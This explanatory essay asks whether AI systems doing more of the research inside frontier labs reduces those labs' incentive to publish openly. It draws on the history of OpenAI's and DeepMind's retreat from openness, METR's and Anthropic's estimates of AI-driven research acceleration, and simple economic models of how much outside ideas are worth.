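# Does Automated AI Research Reduce the Value of Open Science?

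## What open AI research is and how the leading labs moved away from it

Open AI research is the practice of publishing the methods, results, code or trained models behind an AI system so that people outside the organisation can use and test them. During the 2010s, the large technology companies published unusually openly for commercial laboratories, and modern AI grew largely out of papers that anyone could read. The companies that now train the most capable models, known as frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), share considerably less. AI systems have also begun to take over parts of the research, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. This automated AI research may change the value of openness. Labs' reasons for publishing have depended on what outsiders could give them in return, and if AI systems inside a lab can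 supply the same things, publishing may no longer be worthwhile for it.

### Kinds and degrees of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a fully open developer as one that puts all its relevant source code into the public domain as promptly as it can and publishes freely about its algorithms and ideas. He notes that even the most open of the large labs fell short of maximum openness, since a lab could also install permanent webcams so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and join in. He therefore treats openness as having several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree.

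Papers, code, training data and weights each let outsiders do different things. A paper explains a method, and a reader with enough money and skill can try to reproduce it. Code removes much of the guesswork from that attempt. With the training data, outsiders can see what a model learned from and check whether it included the questions the developer later used to test the model. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without paying to train it, although they reveal little about how the developer made it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Knowledge also leaves a lab when its staff talk to colleagues elsewhere or change jobs, and the lab has much less control over this than over its publications.

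Bostrom judged the leading AI developers at the time to be highly but not maximally open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. They sometimes released their code too, and all four companies had given away software platforms for building machine-learning systems. Companies working closer to applications were more secretive even then. The same passage appears in Bostrom's 2016 technical report of the same title, so it describes the field shortly after OpenAI's founding.

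### Who gains when a lab publishes

Openness can have a different value for the lab that publishes, for that lab's country, and for the world. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Releasing them freely therefore lets more people use them at little extra cost, and Bostrom points out that a free flow of information between organisations keeps them from duplicating each other's work. Economists call knowledge that others use without paying its producer a spillover. Spillovers benefit the world at large, but they bring the producer no income and hurt it when the user is a competitor. A country gains when its own firms and universities use a lab's published work but may lose when foreign rivals do, which is one reason some people call for locking down the leading labs.

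The standard example is the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's large language models. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls the paper a classic cautionary tale in an article by Xu (许) (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), for the newspaper China Science Daily. Abdalla says Google patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it. His account leaves out whatever Google gained when researchers elsewhere improved the design, which is much harder to measure than licence fees.

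Bostrom also distinguishes one lab's choice to be open from a rule requiring every lab to be open. A rule would reduce the monopoly profits that help pay for research, so it could speed up or slow down progress. A single lab that opens up voluntarily leaves most of the profit incentive in place, and he finds it plausible that progress would then speed up, especially in theoretical work. But he also cites an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, philanthropic research crowds out so much proprietary innovation that growth falls. Even if openness does speed up progress across the field, that gives a company a reason to publish only if the company shares in the benefits.

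Labs that publish have benefited in four ways. Outsiders supply ideas, results and tools that the lab did not have to pay for. They also find the lab's mistakes. In *Hello World*, the introduction to their research blog, OpenAI's alignment researchers give this as a reason for posting unfinished work. Publishing attracts recruits, since researchers prefer employers who let them build a public reputation. Taking part in open research also helps a lab maintain its absorptive capacity, or its ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from elsewhere.

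A lab has to weigh these gains against the help that publishing gives its competitors. That disadvantage can be smaller than it looks. Bostrom observes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so the originator keeps a head start even after publication. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells consulting to its users. Still, the disadvantage is real, and a lab may stop publishing either because the gains have shrunk or because the disadvantage has grown. When the labs have explained their retreat from openness, they have mostly talked about the help it gives competitors.

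### How the labs closed

In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that it was a non-profit and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. It would also share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Fortune (2015) contrasted this plan with corporate labs, which often published their work but let commercial interests guide it. OpenAI's commitment was limited from the start, since it did not require publication or mention training data or model weights.

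Three weeks later the founders were already discussing when to share less. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He pointed Musk to a blog essay, *Should AI Be Open?*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised it for Musk in an email the same day. *Should AI Be Open?* warns of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI capability. It argues that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

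In a message to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

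OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk. The quotation in the main text of that statement stops before the words about recruitment, but they appear in the full email from the court record of Musk v. Altman, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces. Those words are unusually direct evidence that one of OpenAI's founders valued openness partly for what it brought the lab, and expected the arrangement to be temporary. His reason for ending it was danger, and nothing in the email suggests that he expected outsiders to run out of things to offer.

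The change became plain in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld almost everything another lab would need to reproduce the work, including the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited competition and safety as its reasons. It also said it planned to give further details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

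Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that Sutskever, by then chief scientist, described the secrecy as mainly competitive and said safety would become a more important reason later. In an interview with The Verge, which Fortune (2023) quoted that week, he said of OpenAI's earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." His reason was that he expected artificial general intelligence, AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can, to be too powerful to give away.

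In a clip from the following month, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), OpenAI's chief scientist granted the main argument for open-sourcing, that it keeps power from concentrating in the hands of the people who build AI. He still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future, but he said current capability was not that high. OpenAI had closed anyway, and since he thought the serious danger still lay ahead, that leaves competition as the main reason in 2023.

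Other companies also moved away from open research. Semafor reported in February 2024 that large technology firms had for a decade lured academics with higher pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT started a race to commercialise the research, the top firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract from the newspaper in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to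 convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer paper now.

This account relies on unnamed insiders, and an embargo delays publication rather than preventing it. According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that its rules make clear early on which work researchers can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a lab can publish many papers while holding back the few that would help a competitor most. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of a lab's openness. The head of the startup Iris.ai warned that the restrictions would stifle AI innovation. That would be a loss for everyone else, but it leaves open whether DeepMind would lose anything.

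### What companies publish now

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues made the broadest recent count of company publications. In 2015, Ioannidis was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing startup that turned out to be a fraud, and he wanted to know whether AI startups showed a similar pattern. His team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued above $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They kept only publications with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had contributed substantially. Xu reports that this left 2,077 publications, made up of 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints.

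More than half of the 317 companies had never led a paper, and together they accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies, roughly sixteen firms, had more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone had almost 40%. Within the productive companies, a small group of employees did most of the publishing. Only eight of OpenAI's approximately 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

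Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objects that the count misses how AI companies now publish. Peer review can take months or years, which is slow for a startup, so many firms announce models in blog posts and technical reports and release code or datasets alongside them. Ioannidis and his colleagues did not track these. Ghosh would rather ask whether a company has released enough code, data or weights for others to verify its results and build on them. The objection is a good one, but counting these documents without considering their contents could overstate a company's openness. OpenAI's tally would then include both its alignment blog, which carries work its researchers say they would not otherwise have published, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

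The sample also limits what the figures can show about frontier labs. It includes only private companies, so it leaves out the research arms of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which did much of the publishing that Bostrom described. Many unicorns presumably sell applications and never did basic AI research, so their lack of publications doesn't show a retreat from open research. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, so papers from before 2023 may account for a good deal of OpenAI's large share. The study is better evidence of how few of these companies contribute to the scientific literature than of how much the leading labs have changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study more relevant to that change, which found that AI companies were withholding key information about their work.

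The low count did not surprise Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas. He told Xu that in the drug industry a patent can protect a finding after publication, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosing a technical advance.

Automated research could make that gain smaller still. A lab that publishes draws on thousands of people it does not employ. But if its own AI systems could check one another's results, do the work it used to hire people for, reconstruct what its rivals have found, and propose more ideas than it has the computing power to test, the outside community would have little left to offer. Publishing would still help competitors as much as before. On this argument, a lab whose AI systems do its research would lose almost nothing by keeping that research secret.

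The labs' retreat from openness is weak evidence that automated AI research reduces the value of open science, because it began when people still did nearly all of the research. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods in March 2023, and its chief scientist gave competition as the main reason. A lab may stop publishing to avoid a larger loss even if it still benefits from openness. Supporting the claim would take evidence that those benefits have shrunk, and whether they have depends first on how much of the research AI systems now do.

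## How much AI research is now done by AI systems inside the labs

Automation of AI research has three stages. In assisted automation, AI helps human researchers, for example by completing code or summarising papers. In directed automation, AI does most of the work, but people decide what it works on. In full automation, AI also chooses the direction. How much a lab still needs from outsiders depends partly on which stage it has reached.

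Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, uses internal data to describe how much of the company's research Claude does. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its AI look capable. The figures also predate Anthropic's latest models, so they may understate what AI was doing by the end of 2026.

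### One research cycle

In 2026, choosing research questions was still mostly a job for people. Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind the company's staff in judging which goals are worth pursuing. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

The next step is to design an experiment that could answer the question. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents did all of this. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.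 However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic deploys. Problems with a numerical score also suit agents unusually well, because they can see at once whether a change has helped.

Coding has changed most visibly. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work, and Claude does some of the reviewing too. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents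 on claude.ai.

Claude is also very good at running experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude can fix broken experiments too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

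People keep a larger role in interpreting results. Anthropic says the remaining human strengths include knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But those sessions include engineering as well as research, and a Claude model judged which had succeeded. Delegating so much can also make results harder to interpret for the people still responsible for doing so. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

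The last step in the cycle is deciding what to do next, and Anthropic tested how well its models do this. It took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had started on an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

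These percentages do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. The judge, itself a Claude model, may also favour the kind of suggestion that Claude models make. With only 129 cases, chance could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though Anthropic treats it as only an early signal.

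### How much faster research has become

AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the researcher's output only doubles. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

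Outside researchers were more sceptical. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim in its strictest sense, that AI is worth as much as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times normal speed. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. In May 2026 the AI evaluation group METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

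METR then studied Anthropic from the inside. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

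METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

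That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models were also approaching the top of many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

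METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers at the company told it of "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon.

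The acceleration is much harder to see from outside the labs. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it shows up when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, but someone who looked only at the public ones could mistakenly argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already found that labs often use new models internally before releasing them. An outsider who judges the state of automated research by released models is therefore likely to be some months behind.

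Anthropic's public statements were also slightly more conservative than its private ones. In a report published in August 2026, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of research speed caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it already.

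### Whether AI or computing power deserves the credit

If overall progress doubles, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, which are better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same computing power. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply all of the extra progress. If the two had previously contributed equally, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

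Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and research compute, the computing power that a lab uses for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. If only labour increases, a two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires about four to nine times as much of it. She raises this to roughly ten times because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but staff estimates are the kind of evidence that METR had criticised in the spring.

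The economic researcher Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption that labour alone increased. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves open how much more computing power Anthropic spent on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

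If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and research compute stays the same, progress in this model rises by a factor of about 1.46. But a lab whose researchers can test twice as many ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute. If it doubles research compute as well, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain in proportional terms. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli's main claim is that AI's share is below half.

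This result depends on the lab being able to expand its research compute easily. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli assumes a constant cost for each extra unit of compute and concedes that this is probably wrong. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers. The more steeply that cost rises, the less research compute will have grown and the larger AI's share of the credit. On Tadepalli's figures, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute.

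Tadepalli's account still gives AI an important part in the acceleration, since the extra computing power was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. But it changes what the acceleration implies about the limits of automated research. Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed through extra labour without running short of computing power, which counted against the view that the computing power needed for experiments would soon limit progress. If Anthropic expanded its research compute at the same time, this argument is much weaker, because the company may have avoided a shortage only by buying more. Davidson thought a shortage could still appear later.

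Public information cannot settle the question, because Anthropic has not published how its research compute changed over the year. Tadepalli is right that METR left a gap by excluding training compute, and his figure is best read as showing how large that gap could be. The 80% estimate was itself tentative.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research at almost the same time. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report from October, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen steadily. The new model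 scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 80% measure different things, so the two companies could divide work between people and AI in much the same way. Anthropic's figure is the share of code that Claude wrote, including code written on an engineer's instructions, while DeepMind's is the share of changes in which a person took any part. If an engineer asks for a new feature and an AI system writes all of it, the work counts towards both figures. The companies disagree about whether using AI had made research faster overall.

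Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November, six weeks after Gemini 4 Argon came out. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that AI now helps with tasks including designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. It also notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

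The two statements may be compatible. Improvements become harder to find as a field advances, so AI could be doing a great deal of useful work that only keeps progress at its previous rate. Faster releases also do not necessarily mean faster growth in capability, since a company can release several variants of one generation of models in quick succession. The safety report is stronger evidence than the interview because it is based on a measured trend, while the interview included no comparable figure. However, the report describes the company in October, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the situation can change considerably within a year.

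### What outsiders could measure

Researchers who accept the same figures still disagree about where automation is heading, partly because they disagree about which human contributions matter. Some argue that choosing the right problem is the essential part of research, so AI remains an assistant as long as people choose the problems. Anthropic answers that fundamental new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. More data on coding speed will not settle how much the remaining human work is worth.

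Public research gives another reason for caution. METR's August note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the history of records in several areas of discovery. For algorithmic optimisation, these included the fastest training runs for a small language model and a small image classifier. The pace of improvement showed no clear change in either contest, although people had already used AI to set some of the records, whereas the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had sped up noticeably. METR found the lack of a clear change puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they tried. The labs may be ahead because they have better models and far more computing power to run them on. The gains may also be smaller than they appear from inside a company.

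Better measurements would narrow the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The computing figures bear directly on Tadepalli's objection because, over time, they would show whether research compute had grown along with AI's contribution to the labour. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data to verify such numbers. Comparable reports from other labs would matter just as much, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently publish percentages that sound alike but measure different things.

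On present evidence, Anthropic has reached directed automation. Claude writes most of the code, runs experiments and can design them once someone has defined the problem, while people choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Google DeepMind has reached a similar point in coding, but it is less clear how far this extends to the rest of its research. Neither company has shown that its AI can set the direction of its research, though that could change soon. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. For now, people at both labs still choose most of the research questions, and they can take good ones from anyone who publishes them.

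## How automation changes what an outside idea is worth

An outside idea's value to a lab depends on whether the idea adds to the lab's own work, makes that work more productive or repeats it. A lab whose AI systems produce ten times as much research therefore does not necessarily need outsiders a tenth as much.

A simple model separates these possibilities. Let X be the useful research a lab produces in a year, and E the useful research it obtains from people it does not employ. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose automation raises X tenfold, which is about Cotra's estimate of how much AI had increased research labour at Anthropic. The quantity that matters is the marginal value of an outside idea, meaning the extra progress the lab would make if it received one more.

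### A smaller share of a larger total

Outside ideas can keep their value even as their share of a lab's progress falls. Suppose the lab's progress is X + E, where X comes from inside research and E from outside research. With X = 70 and E = 30, outsiders supply 30% of the total. If X rises to 700, their share falls to 30 out of 730, or about 4%, but one more outside idea still adds as much progress as it did before.

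The share of progress that depends on outsiders can still affect whether a lab publishes its work. This lab would once have lost 30% of its progress by cutting itself off from outsiders, and now it would lose 4%. It also has ten times as much research to publish, so publishing everything may help its rivals much more than it used to. Secrecy could therefore become the better choice for the lab even though each outside idea is worth as much as before.

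The calculation also assumes that only the lab automates. If AI also raised E tenfold, the outside share would stay at 30%. Outsiders have hardware to work with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. But much of that computing power presumably serves purposes other than AI research, and outsiders can't use the labs' unreleased models.

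### When in-house research makes outside ideas more useful

Outside ideas can also gain value from automation. Suppose that progress is

X^0.7 × E^0.3.

In this formula, inside and outside research are complements, so more of one makes the other more useful. A tenfold rise in X multiplies progress by 10^0.7, or about five. It multiplies the marginal value of an outside idea by the same factor, because the lab can do more with each one. Losing half of the outside ideas would reduce the lab's progress by about 19% both before and after automation, but the absolute loss would be about five times as large after automation.

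One reason to expect something like this is that research consists of many tasks, and doing one faster does not remove the need for the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI development as a set of complementary tasks that either human researchers or AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips can perform. In such a model, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit overall progress. Outsiders' help therefore becomes more valuable as AI takes over the other tasks if they are good at one that AI cannot yet do, such as proposing unfamiliar questions, but not if they mostly write code and run routine experiments.

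The formula is wrong at the extremes. It implies that a lab with no outside ideas would make no progress, which is plainly false. But its main implication holds much more widely. Raising X cannot reduce the marginal value of outside ideas, and may increase it, under any formula in which doubling both X and E doubles progress and extra units of either one alone bring the same or smaller gains.

Automation, then, makes outside ideas less valuable only if research as a whole has diminishing returns. There is good reason to think it does. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, as the blogger Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. Inside and outside researchers are also looking for many of the same ideas, so an outsider may offer the lab something it already has.

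### When the lab would have found the idea anyway

Suppose a lab runs n independent searches for improvements, each with a 1% chance of finding a particular idea. The chance that none of them finds it is 0.99^n. With 50 searches, the idea is still new to the lab 61% of the time when an outsider publishes it. With 500 searches, it is new less than 1% of the time, so the tenfold increase in searches has removed almost all of the outside idea's expected value to the lab.

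The argument that automation makes outside ideas nearly worthless depends on this kind of duplication and on how hard the ideas are to find. The table gives the chance that an outside idea is still new to the lab.

| Chance that one search finds the idea | 50 searches | 500 searches | 5,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | under 1% | almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | under 1% |
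| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Each time a lab runs ten times as many searches, it can reach ideas that are ten times harder to find. Suppose that nine in ten outside ideas have a 1-in-100 chance of turning up in any one search, and the remaining tenth, the unusual ones, have a 1-in-10,000 chance. When the lab goes from 50 searches to 500, the proportion of outside ideas that are new to it falls from 64% to 10%, and nearly all of those are unusual. The average outside idea has lost most of its value to the lab, but an unusual one has lost hardly any. The lab would still want to hear from outsiders, provided it could pick out the few ideas it lacked without too much effort reading the rest.

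The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but 500 copies of one AI model may search in similar ways. If together they find only as much as 50 independent researchers would, an idea that each researcher has a 1-in-100 chance of finding is still new to them 61% of the time.

### Ideas that the lab cannot afford to test

An idea is of little use to a lab until someone tests it. Tadepalli notes that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. He takes his formula for the pace of software progress, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

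The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that a lab whose staff worked twice as fast, with twice the compute for experiments, would progress twice as fast. Labour here means how fast existing staff work, and he considers increasing their speed much more useful than increasing headcount by the same proportion. He is unsure of the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. He also intends the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for cognitive labour, based on its share of research spending in American data. That figure covers all kinds of research, many of which need far less computing power than AI research does.

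If labour rises tenfold and research compute stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. In the additive example, the lab's own output would then rise from 70 to about 248 instead of 700, and the outside share would fall to 11% instead of 4%.

By the same formula, after the tenfold rise, an extra hour of labour adds only about 35% as much progress as before, while an extra unit of compute adds about 3.5 times as much. An untested idea from outside therefore loses value, because it mainly saves the lab labour, while a published result that spares the lab a large experiment gains value, because it saves compute. Saved compute becomes ten times as valuable relative to saved labour, whatever the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.3, saved labour keeps 20% of its former value and saved compute doubles in value. With an exponent of 0.7, saved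 labour keeps 50% and saved compute becomes five times as valuable.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas and enough compute to test 100 of them. An outside idea of typical quality has about a 10% chance of being tested, and if it is, it displaces an in-house idea that may have been almost as good. Once AI systems have produced 10,000 ideas and the lab can still test only 100, the chance falls to about 1%. An exceptional idea would still deserve a test, but the lab would need good research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, to recognise it beforehand. A report that one of the 100 planned experiments does not work is useful immediately, because the lab can test another idea instead.

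But most outsiders cannot afford the experiments that a frontier lab would most like to avoid running itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It notes that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments.

Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large ones. In another analysis, Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in AI efficiency might come from a few changes whose effect grows with training compute. An outsider who tested such a change on a small model could easily miss most of its benefit. The results that would save a frontier lab the most compute are therefore likely to come from other frontier labs, which have become much less willing to publish them.

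How scarce compute becomes depends on how easily labour can replace it. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate this elasticity for frontier AI research. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in their baseline model, but the elasticity was close to zero when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

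These two results have different consequences for outsiders. If labour easily replaces compute, an automated lab can replace many experiments with reasoning, and published results are worth less than Greenblatt's formula implies. If the elasticity is near zero, extra thinking from either AI systems or outsiders soon stops helping, and only choosing better experiments or saving compute makes a difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this extreme assumption for simplicity, treating experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on research compute and wages, so their estimates leave a wide range of elasticities plausible.

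Recent events count against the most extreme version, in which labour contributes nothing, because METR attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate was about two. He may have underestimated how much faster AI would make researchers, so the miss does not by itself discredit his formula. In April he put that speedup at about 1.55 times. With his preferred exponents, and two-thirds of AI progress coming from better algorithms, doubling the overall pace would require a speedup of about 5.3 times.

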